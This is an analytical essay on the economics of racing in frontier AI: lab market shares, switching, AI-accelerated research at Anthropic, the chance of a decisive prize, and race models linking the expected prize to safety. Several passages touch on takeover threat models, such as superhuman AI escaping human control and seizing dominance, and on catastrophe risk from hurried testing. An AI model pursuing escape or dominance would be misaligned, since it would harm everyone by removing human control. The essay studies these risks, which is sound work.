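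The expectation looks wrong for the business market as a whole, since Anthropic now outsells OpenAI and sells mostly to businesses, but it may still be right for these 100 companies. The Decoder also notes that a16z has invested in OpenAI. Each investor's survey ranks the lab it has invested in first, and Ramp shares several investors with Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). Real differences between customers could also explain the gap. Very large companies change suppliers slowly, and many buy OpenAI's models through a cloud company they already use.

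### Switching, and buying from several labs

Customers can switch from one lab to another or pay both. Menlo found that only 11% switched. Market shares could still change a lot, because the market more than doubled in the six months to mid-2025 and about 58% of the spending at the end of that period was new. A lab can lose its lead without losing any customers if new customers, and existing customers with new projects, choose other labs.

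Paying both Anthropic and OpenAI has become normal. In September 2026, 43.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 55.9% paid for any AI. The first two shares add up to 84.4%, so at least 28.5% of the businesses paid both. That is at least 65% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp and 70% of OpenAI's.

Kharazian suggested two explanations in February, when 16% paid both labs. Engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, or companies may be trying Anthropic as a second supplier before choosing one. The second explanation implies that the overlap should shrink, but it had grown by September. If most customers already have accounts with both labs, they can move work between them without a new contract, and an early lab can keep the account while losing the work.

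Kharazian considers the cost of switching providers "minimal". His *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did the same tasks as Anthropic's agent more cheaply. But by October Anthropic's lead among Ramp's businesses had lasted at least seven months, so lower cost alone has not been enough to reverse it. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* also found no sign that American labs were losing business customers to cheaper Chinese models, though companies do use those models for particular tasks.

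The biggest buyers have the most freedom to switch labs. About 1% of companies account for 80% of Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Freedom Bunker. Companies that have signed or seen large contracts told Kharazian that buyers have more bargaining power than the labs, and get discounts from labs that want them to commit to higher spending. In September, Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's tokens fell by 13%, even though slightly more of them paid the company. An early lead with the biggest buyers seems to be worth little once an equal model is available, although there is no good public record of how often they have switched.

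Developers who use OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many labs' models through one account, can change models by editing a line of code. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin found that new models there gained users quickly and then levelled off within weeks. Some took users from rival models, while others mostly added new use. Many apps used several models at once.

*State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, found more loyalty. It grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model and tracked how many stayed. Most groups drifted away, but a few early groups kept using the same model long after newer models appeared. The report concludes that the first model to solve a user's problem tends to keep that user.

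This is good evidence that being first can bring a lasting gain, because these users could have left very easily. But *State of AI* shows more clearly that the early groups stayed than why they did. A model that suits a task unusually well would keep its users whether or not it arrived first. Even if these users stayed because the model was first, the gain is a loyal minority, and a lab would have to be first at many separate tasks to build a large share this way.

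### People who use chatbots

The case for a lasting first-mover advantage is strongest among individual users. ChatGPT, the first popular chatbot, opened to the public in November 2022, and OpenAI had the best model for most of the next 15 months. OpenAI has lost first place on Epoch's index five times since then, but ChatGPT still had 1.2 billion weekly users in late 2026, according to OpenAI figures relayed by Freedom Bunker.

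Network effects are probably not the reason, since Arbel and Tokson find few of them in AI products. They also observe that not everyone chooses the cleverest model, because people also care about speed, style and cost. Someone who asks for recipes or help with an email may never notice that another company's model is a few points better, so habit and a famous name can be enough to keep them using the same one.

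Few of OpenAI's individual users pay, and the company's operating loss was about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter reported, compared with $567 million for Anthropic, with share-based pay included in both. Part of that loss comes from spending on research and future computing power, so it doesn't measure the cost of serving free users. OpenAI forecast that its total revenue would triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. If it meets that forecast through advertising and subscriptions, its early start with individuals will have paid very well. OpenAI made the forecast for investors while it was struggling to close a funding round.

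### Early, or strong in other ways

eMarketer credits OpenAI's lead among large companies to "first-mover advantage, brand trust, and broad API integration", in *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. These are hard to tell apart, because OpenAI became well known by arriving early and then had time to connect its models to other companies' software.

OpenAI started early with both individuals and businesses, selling to them under the same name and with the same computing power. It kept first place with individuals but lost it with businesses, which suggests that neither the name nor the early start was enough on its own. Businesses have more reason to compare models, and they pay in proportion to how much they use.

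Google shows that a company can succeed without an early lead. It has held first place on the index for only 39 days, yet in Menlo's estimate it had a fifth of companies' AI usage by mid-2025. It already sold cloud services to many of those companies, and its phones and search engine reach billions of people.

Anthropic's rise can be used as evidence for or against the value of being first. Anthropic entered late, and between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 it led Epoch's general index for only 124 days in all, the last of them in September 2024. Its share of companies' usage still rose from 24% to 32% over the following months, and 19 months after losing the lead it overtook OpenAI on Ramp's index, without having led Epoch's again. Epoch's index may have hidden a lead in coding, in which case Anthropic gained from the quality of its models. Or companies may have adopted Claude for coding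 in the summer of 2024, when it was the best model, and stayed after it was overtaken. In that case, a lead of 84 days brought a lasting benefit, which OpenAI's 200 days in the lead immediately afterwards did not undo.

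## Could being first to much more capable AI be a different kind of prize?

In recent years, AI labs' leads have been short and customers have moved between labs, but people led almost all AI research during that time. If AI systems did the research instead, the lab with the best model would also have the best researchers, and its lead could grow instead of closing. Past markets would then provide little evidence of how much being first to much more capable AI is worth, because AI systems had barely begun to do this research.

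Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warning that if AI progress began to accelerate without any extra people or chips, labs with "relatively small gaps in technical skill could see large gaps open up" in what their models can do. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### How a lead could grow

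To start the process, a lab needs a model that does AI research better than any model its rivals can use. Selling that model weakens the lead, because rivals can then use it to speed up their own research.

The model must also speed up research as a whole. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has already become the slowest step. If AI made 80% of research work ten times faster and left the other 20% unchanged, research would go 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time at all, research would go only five times faster.

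Faster research must then improve models more quickly than new ideas become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

Even if all this happens, the lead may not get longer in months, but a lead of the same length would be worth much more. Suppose models gain one point a month on Epoch AI's index, the leader is three months ahead, and models that reach a certain level make research four times faster. By the time the follower reaches that level, three months after the leader, the leader is 12 points ahead instead of three. Both labs then move at the same speed, with the follower still three months behind. Twelve points is more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out 14 months apart.

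The leader would still have to turn those three months into a permanent advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review claims that a country with AI far more capable than people could find a rival's submarines and missile launchers, or shoot down its missiles, and so remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, that other writers expect spies to erase the lead, and that any invention still has to go through procurement and production. A company would need another way to make its lead permanent, such as using the months to buy up chips or take over whole lines of business.

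### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has the best public figures on the early steps. It introduced an index that rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0, where AI isn't used, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

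Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction or played a greater role. None of the work reached AL5, the level at which AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages.

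The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude's 26% of the work took no time and everything else continued at its old pace, Anthropic's research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the increase (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

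Outsiders can't properly check this estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. If so, the gain comes at least partly from methods a rival could copy, and Anthropic's advantage depends on keeping them secret. McCandlish also said that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that development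 could speed up further by default.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress does not show that progress has begun to amplify itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. In that model, self-amplification depends on whether the feedback from better AI grows faster than the difficulty of further research.

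### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure that balance. In their model, a lab's algorithmic efficiency rises when it needs less computing power to train a model of given ability. Greater efficiency produces better models, and better models speed up the search for more efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × research gain per point × points gained from efficiency > 1

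The return to research is how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. The last term is estimated at 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. Each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

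Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude, which comes to about 9% per point over 16 points. They would have had to become roughly ten times as fast to reach the threshold.

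The threshold also determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. Suppose two labs have the same staff and chips, but one has better algorithms. Below the threshold, the leader's algorithms improve by a smaller percentage each month than the follower's, so the gap shrinks, while above it they improve by a larger percentage and the gap grows. If the 9% estimate is right, labs are still below the threshold, which fits the short leads of recent years.

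The estimate is rough and could be wrong in either direction. The authors think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain per point would be only 4%. But they also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting everything that goes into a model, has been growing tenfold a year. With that figure in their formula and research effort still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. Research effort may have more than tripled, though, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

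The authors think the feedback is strengthening, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They think one is more likely in narrow abilities where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, than in messier work. A lab could then pull far ahead at improving algorithms but not at much of what customers pay for. The acceleration might also be temporary, since some parts of the process have little room left to improve. For example, software that already runs at half the maximum speed of its chips can at most double in speed.

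### Leaks, electricity and chips

Arbel and Tokson, who argue that there is no AI race to win, accept that recursive self-improvement could create a lasting lead. But they think the lead would last only if progress became exponential, and they doubt that it would. Returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and larger AI models have improved by roughly equal steps for each doubling of computing power. Hardware, factories and electricity would eventually limit progress, and China may be able to expand its power supply faster than the United States. If progress isn't exponential, they expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves.

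Equal steps don't rule out progress that accelerates by itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points, yet progress could still accelerate by itself if each point speeds up research enough.

The hardware limit is more convincing. Some evidence suggests that better algorithms help mainly when a lab also has more computing power. In the extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until the lab bought more chips. This would slow a leader that was pulling away, but it could also protect a lab that already had the most chips, whether or not it was first.

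Leaks and theft could shrink the leader's advantage. A rival that learns a leaked method still has to build its own version, as DeepSeek did within about four months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, but one that steals the model itself gets the automated researcher with it. Arbel and Tokson consider AI models easier to steal than nuclear secrets because private companies keep them in networked data centres. However, a four-month delay would matter far more if research were moving several times faster.

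### Who would keep the gains

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive and investor who studies the economics of AI at Stanford, doubts that being first would pay even if the technology worked. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026), he writes that many lab leaders and investors expect the first lab that builds artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do, will take in roughly as much as the world's white-collar workers earn, about $30 trillion a year. He expects the gains to go to the companies that use AI, and then to their customers. For example, if AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, competition pushes the price of a $4 loaf towards $0.40.

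Graylin cites a study he co-wrote of 51 business deployments of AI. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI agents worked alone and passed difficult cases to people, and 30% where people had to approve the agents' work. The study attributed the differences between companies to how they were organised, and never to the model they used. He also compares the labs to Cisco, which sold the equipment that built the internet. Cisco's shares fell by more than 86% after March 2000 and took until December 2025 to recover, although the internet grew as its backers had predicted.

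This is a strong argument against expecting a large lasting share. It is a weaker argument against a decisive prize, because it assumes that several labs sell similar models. If only one lab had AI that could run whole businesses, it could keep that AI to itself and compete with its own customers. The lab would still have to build those businesses, and the hardest problems in the 51 deployments mostly concerned people, data and procedures.

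Graylin also points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. But that is about four times as long as GPT-4's lead, the longest so far, and an AI lab whose research was speeding up could do a lot in four years.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that AI is unlikely to become a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could, like water supply. Arbel and Tokson, who cite them, see strong arguments on both sides. Training a model is a large one-time cost however many customers use it, which favours a single seller. But every answer also uses computing power, so costs grow with sales. If Salib and Goldstein are right, the first lab is less likely to win a lasting share of the market. Their argument is less relevant, though, to whether a lab could get ahead by using its model for its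 own research.

### How far a small chance goes

Suppose an ordinary lead is worth $1 billion and a decisive prize $1 trillion. Both figures are invented, but $1 trillion is close to what investors thought the whole of Anthropic was worth in May 2026. Even a small chance of the decisive prize then makes up most of the expected value, which is each prize multiplied by its probability:

| Chance of the decisive prize | Ordinary lead | Decisive prize, on average | Total | Decisive prize's share |
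|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 9% |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| 1% | $1 billion | $10 billion | $11 billion | 91% |
| 10% | $1 billion | $100 billion | $101 billion | 99% |

For a leader who puts the chance of a decisive prize at 1%, proof that an ordinary lead is worth nothing would lower the total by only 9%. Market evidence could also make the decisive prize look less likely, but probably not by much. Suppose the chance of seeing short leads so far was 95% if no decisive prize exists and 80% if one does. The second figure is high because even people who believe in the prize think AI has only just begun to speed up research. Seeing short leads should then lower the leader's estimate from 1% to about 0.84%, and the total from $11 billion to $9.4 billion.

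So market data might change the mind of someone racing for customers, but it should hardly affect someone racing for a decisive prize. That person would learn more from how much each new model speeds up research and how soon rivals match the speed-up. Anthropic has mostly kept that information out of METR's report.

But a leading lab should not count the whole $11 billion as a reason to hurry, because saving a month on testing would only improve its chance of being first. If the month raised that chance by five percentage points, it would be worth 5% of the $11 billion, or $550 million.

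The sum also leaves out what could go wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that if AI far more capable than people escaped human control, it might itself take the dominant position the racers wanted. Suppose the month saved on testing also added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that the lab would count as a $1 trillion loss. That would cost the lab $1 billion on average, nearly twice what it gained by hurrying, not counting the harm to everyone else. The lab might still hurry if it expected a rival to take the same risk.

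Nobody knows how likely the decisive prize is. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert saw a 20% chance that the computing power behind AI models, adjusted for better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, said 8%. Someone who started from 10%, and gave the first lab a one-in-ten chance of turning such an acceleration into a permanent lead, would put the overall chance of that lead at 1%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, they would put it at 0.1%. At 1%, the decisive prize would be ten times as valuable as an ordinary lead, while at 0.1% the two would be equally valuable. There is no record of past cases to show which guess is closer.

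## Are the beliefs exaggerated, and why might they persist?

Few claims about being first in AI include a date and a checkable outcome. The clearest is Anthropic's 2023 forecast to investors, reported by AIwire, that nobody would catch the makers of the best 2025 and 2026 models in later rounds of training. Those rounds have barely begun, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

Anthropic's forecast looks reasonable so far if "anyone" meant companies outside the leading group, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set every record on Epoch AI's index. It looks weak if Anthropic meant that the leaders would pull steadily away from everyone behind them, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the model that held the record in February when it came out in July 2026. The forecast will have failed on both readings if a fourth company sets a record in 2027 or 2028.

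Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, made a stronger claim in an internal email that the New York Times reported in April 2023. He wrote that when the industry suddenly shifts to a new technology, whoever releases a product first wins in the long run "just because they got started first". According to VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh*, he added that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. His claim has failed among businesses, where Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite starting later, but it has held among individuals for almost four years.

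Amodei made two more forecasts in his January 2025 essay, and both are still undecided. He gave 2026 or 2027 as the most likely dates for AI smarter than almost all humans, and more than a year of that period remains. He also predicted that fewer companies would keep up as training grew more expensive. Only three companies have set records since, but others have stayed within months of them.

Three speakers are a small sample, and their claims are probably bolder than most, since reporters quote confident forecasts more often than cautious ones. Leaders have also forecast too low, as Anthropic did in 2025 for its 2026 revenue, although that mistake was about demand and not the value of being first.

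| Prize | Verdict so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales during a lead | Real but brief; leaders have seldom exaggerated it | Weekly sales before and after a rival catches up |
| Lasting share, businesses | Exaggerated, if the claim is that the first company stays first | Whether Anthropic keeps its lead after a rival has a clearly better coding model |
| Lasting share, individuals | Held so far | Whether ChatGPT keeps its users when a rival is plainly better or cheaper |
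| Decisive prize | Too early to judge | Whether one lab's faster research widens its lead over several generations of models |

### What people inside AI companies expect

According to Graylin, Elon Musk has said that AI will make the American economy ten times larger in a decade, which would take growth of about 26% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 69 economists, 38 forecasters with a strong record and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5% a year to 2030, compared with the 2.0% that government and private forecasters typically expect.

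Karger and colleagues also asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Every group thought it the least likely of three scenarios. For that scenario, the median forecast among company staff and policy specialists combined was annual growth of 3.7% to 2030 and 5.3% by the late 2040s.

Graylin concludes that either the staff are wrong or the executives are telling investors a story. He writes that none of these forecasts doubles trend growth, but 5.3% is about three times the 1.7% that official and private forecasters expect in the long run. The survey is also weak evidence of a gap between staff and leaders. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it, and the company sample came from research and engineering staff, so it doesn't show how chief executives would have answered.

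The forecasts don't show who will win, either. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, growing at 2.5% instead of 2.0% for five years would raise annual output by about $0.8 trillion by the end. If AI caused all of that and one lab collected a tenth of it, the lab would take in $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic does now. A lab could also take sales from existing companies without adding to growth. So someone could expect modest growth and still expect one lab to earn a very large sum, or expect rapid growth with the gains split among five labs.

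The survey is more relevant to the decisive prize. Someone who expected a lab to set off runaway progress before 2030 would probably forecast faster growth, though slow adoption and regulation could hold growth back for years after the technology existed.

### What the history of pioneers leaves out

If leaders do overrate being first, one reason may be the history they learn from. Many studies that found large rewards for pioneers used PIMS, a database of existing businesses in which one informant at each business reported whether it was "one of the pioneers". This method leaves out every pioneer that closed and relies on the informant's memory. In PIMS, 52% of the businesses called themselves pioneers, including several in the same market.

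Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used 450 articles and 125 books written while each market was forming to identify the first company to sell in each of 36 product categories, whether or not it had survived. These pioneers held an average of 10% of their markets, compared with about 30% for pioneers in the PIMS data. About half of the difference comes from counting the 17 pioneers that failed and had no market share. The 19 that survived averaged 19%.

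The rest probably comes from mistaking later entrants for pioneers. In 1967 the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's, rather than McDonald's, as a pioneer in restaurant franchising. MITS made a personal computer before Apple, which many people think was first. Golder and Tellis suspect that successful companies come to remember themselves as first. The firms that led each market when it began to grow quickly held 28% of it on average, close to the PIMS figure for "pioneers", but they had entered 13 years after the real pioneer.

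The history of AI could be distorted in the same way. If OpenAI is the largest lab in 2035, people will recall that it had the first popular chatbot, and if Anthropic is the largest, they will recall its early lead in coding. Either company's success would then look like proof that first movers win.

The result is fairly robust, because Golder and Tellis deliberately chose two of their three samples to favour pioneers. They attribute the higher failure rate for makers of durable goods (67%, against 28% for other goods) to faster technological change, and AI is certainly changing fast. In categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years, so ChatGPT's lead among individuals is not yet unusually long. But Golder and Tellis measured market share, not profit, so they count a pioneer that closed as a failure even if it made good money first. They also didn't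 study whether executives base decisions on famous survivors.

### Overconfidence about winning

A leader who correctly judges the size of a prize can still misjudge the chance of winning it. The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested for this kind of error in a 1999 experiment, which Danková and Servátka (2019) describe and repeat in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*.

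Each player had $10 and chose whether to enter a market with room for a set number of successful firms. If there was room for two, the top-ranked entrant gained $33, the second gained $17, and every other entrant lost $10. Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, and players' scores on puzzles or a trivia quiz decided it in others. If more than seven players entered a market with room for two, the entrants as a group lost money.

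Camerer and Lovallo found that more people entered when skill decided the ranking, and that entry was highest when players had volunteered knowing this. Players also guessed how many others would enter, and Camerer and Lovallo concluded from these guesses that entrants were mainly overrating their own skill, not underestimating the number of competitors. AI lab founders also chose to compete on skill against others who had made the same choice.

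But six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka ran the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that skill-based ranking led more people to enter. Volunteers who knew about the skill contest entered less often. A second experiment, which ranked people by how well they added numbers, found no effect. Most people who run frontier labs are men, so the original result may still apply to them, but relying on it would be unwise.

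If lab leaders are overconfident, they will race too hard even if they value the prize correctly. Suppose three equally good labs compete for a lasting market share worth $10 billion, and each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning. Each will value the contest at $5 billion, but its average value to each lab is about $3.3 billion.

Players in contest experiments overspend even when the prize is a known sum of money. In a common design, they buy chances to win it, and each player's probability of winning equals his or her share of the total spending. If everyone plays to maximise expected earnings, each of n players should spend

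prize × (n − 1) / n²

In theory, two players competing for $100 should spend $25 each. Roman Sheremeta's review *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) covered 30 such experiments, and in the median experiment people spent 72% more than the theoretical amount. At that rate, two players would spend a total of $86 to win $100, and four players would spend $129. Some people seem to value winning for its own sake. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, more than 40% of players paid to compete for a prize of zero.

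Optimists may also end up in charge because investors choose them. Suppose the first lab gains a lasting 20 percentage points of market share, and 100 founders make honest estimates of that gain, spread evenly between zero and 40. If investors finance the 25 founders with the highest estimates, those founders will expect 35 points on average. They will overestimate the gain by 75%, even though the average estimate of all 100 founders was correct. Replacing one of them would not help much if investors chose the successor in the same way.

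### The dot-com years

In the late 1990s many internet companies followed a strategy called "get big fast". They cut prices, advertised heavily and accepted losses because they expected whichever company grew large first to keep its customers through lower costs and network effects. *Limits to Growth in the New Economy* (2003), by Rogelio Oliva, John Sterman and Martin Giese, examines this strategy using a simulation model of online retailing. In the model, a retailer that grows faster than it can hire and train staff gives worse service and may lose the customers it paid to attract.

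While investors were paying for growth, though, the doctrine seemed to work, because a company that grew quickly could sell shares at a higher price and spend the money on growing further. Graylin's example is Cisco, which became the world's most valuable company in March 2000, at about $555 billion, and which analysts predicted would be the first to reach a trillion. Its revenue fell after the crash and took several years to pass its old peak. Investors were right about the internet but overestimated how much of the gain Cisco would keep.

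Graylin thinks money is circulating in a similar way in AI. Cloud companies invest in labs, and the labs sign computing contracts with them. He writes that gains on stakes in private AI companies made up nearly 60% of the income of Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the first quarter of 2026. While valuations keep rising, a lab that overestimates the value of being first can go on raising money, and nothing forces its leaders to reconsider.

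The comparison is limited because many dot-com companies never had much revenue, while Anthropic already sells billions of dollars' worth of AI a month. Graylin expects those sales to slow once the rush to try AI agents passes. Amazon grew quickly at a loss and went on to dominate online retailing, so the doctrine was not wrong for everyone. People also remember Amazon's success much more easily than they remember the retailers that tried the same thing and closed.

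### Explanations in which nobody is mistaken

Golder and Tellis thought firms rush to market, even though pioneers do so poorly, probably because of the expected profits. Even a small chance of long-term dominance can justify the risk if the payoff is large enough, and a pioneer can charge monopoly prices until a competitor enters. Camerer and Lovallo also noted that some businesses that appear to have failed entered a market briefly, made money and left.

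A lab leader who puts the chance of a decisive prize at 1% could therefore sensibly race while expecting not to get it. Ninety-nine in 100 such races would end without the prize, and the racers would look foolish in hindsight. This explains the labs' spending better than their language. Schillace did not write that the first company might win, and Anthropic did not tell investors that the leading group had a small chance of becoming uncatchable.

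Labs may also be spending to insure against falling behind. Suppose a lab with $68 billion in yearly sales thinks that falling several months behind would create a 5% chance of losing half of those sales for a year. Avoiding that risk is worth $1.7 billion in sales, so the lab could reasonably spend heavily to keep up even if it saw no benefit in being first. Its spending would look the same from outside as that of a lab that expected to win everything.

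Finally, leaders may exaggerate because investors reward it. If every rival promises a market worth trillions, a founder who describes a modest one raises less money and buys fewer chips. Investors may know this and discount all the promises equally. The exaggeration would then mislead nobody, but a lab that stopped on its own would still raise less money. Schillace's email is some evidence against this explanation, because he was writing to colleagues, not investors. But it is only one email, and he may have overstated the point to make them hurry.

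## How does the expected prize affect speed and safety in models of a race?

The prize that lab leaders expect endangers other people only if it changes how fast the labs move or how careful they are. This is true whether the leaders are mistaken, gambling sensibly or exaggerating for investors. Economists study the effect with models because nobody can rerun the AI industry with lower expectations. They specify what each lab gains by arriving early and what everyone loses in a disaster, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing only its own.

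### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety of 0.4, its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

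How much safety the winner can maintain depends on enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' term for how much a team minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a version in which an enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The follower can still win by choosing 0.2 less safety than the leader. If the leader's safety is s and enmity is e, winning that way is worth s − 0.2 to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = 0.2/e. If the leader took any more care than that, the follower would undercut it. In general, up to a maximum of 1,

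winner's safety = lead / enmity

With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1 and 60% at an enmity of 0.5. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can choose complete safety.

The expected prize affects safety through enmity, which measures how bad a team thinks losing is compared with a disaster. In an invented example, winning is worth $100 billion, coming second $50 billion, and a disaster nothing. Losing is then half as bad as a disaster, so enmity is 0.5. If the teams believed that winning was worth $200 billion, with second place unchanged, enmity would rise to 0.75 and the chance of disaster from 60% to 73%. But if they believed that both had doubled, enmity would stay at 0.5 and they would be as careful as before. In this model, a leader who expects AI to be worth trillions has no extra reason to skimp on safety unless the trillions go mainly to whoever is first.

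Bova and colleagues use this to argue for a windfall clause, a promise by every lab to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner gave away half, and all the teams valued the donations as much as their own profits, enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The chance of disaster in the example would then fall from 60% to 20%.

In this derivation, the leader has to be fast enough to discourage the follower, so the speed it needs depends on the follower's enmity. Persuading only the leader that second place is comfortable would change nothing unless the leader became content to lose.

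More teams increase the risk of disaster. With three teams whose capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, Bova and colleagues' formula gives an average disaster risk of 75% at an enmity of 0.5, and 53% at 0.25. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 83%. According to *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams and enmity raise the risk most when taking risks matters more than skill.

### A race measured in months

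Nobody has measured enmity, and the model of Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include time, so it can't show how much a smaller prize would delay the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, describes the race in months and percentages. Three labs each divide their computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Gan fixes safety research at 5%, and each lab chooses a share for research on stronger models that it keeps throughout the race.

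The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that spends half its computing power on research finishes in 18 months, and one that spends a quarter finishes in 22.1 months. The delay is small because total computing power doubles every six months regardless of how the lab divides it, and because research speed rises only with the square root of the computing power spent on research.

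Arrival dates then set the odds of winning the prize. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. If κ is zero, the prize is a lottery in which arrival dates don't matter, and if κ is very large, the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan uses 0.075, so a one-month lead multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a one-year lead by about 2.5.

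Every lab that survives also keeps some value of its own, whether or not it wins. Suppose three evenly matched labs each have $100 billion of their own value and compete for a $300 billion prize. The prize is then half of the industry's $600 billion total, so the prize share, π, is 50%, as in Gan's main case. Each lab would expect a third of the prize plus its own value, or $200 billion.

If any lab causes a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, all the labs lose everything. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge grows. A year of safety research at the 5% level cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Moving slowly gives this knowledge more time to grow, but it also keeps the labs at each dangerous stage for longer. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay. V is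 measured in cumulative hazard, the danger added up over time, and a 1% cumulative hazard is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe.

### The racing condition

If one lab arrived a month earlier while its rivals kept to their plans, it would receive its money a month sooner. At Gan's monthly discount rate r of 0.25%, that is worth $0.5 billion on an expected $200 billion. The lab's chance of winning would also rise by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $5 billion on a $300 billion prize. The month is therefore worth $5.5 billion to the lab, or 2.75% of what it expects to earn.

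If all three labs arrived a month earlier, cumulative hazard would rise by V. If only one did, it would rise by V/3, and that lab would count only its own possible loss of $200 billion. The lab stops speeding up when V/3 reaches 2.75%, which happens at V = 8.25% (Gan rounds this to 8.3%).

For any number of labs N, the balance is

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

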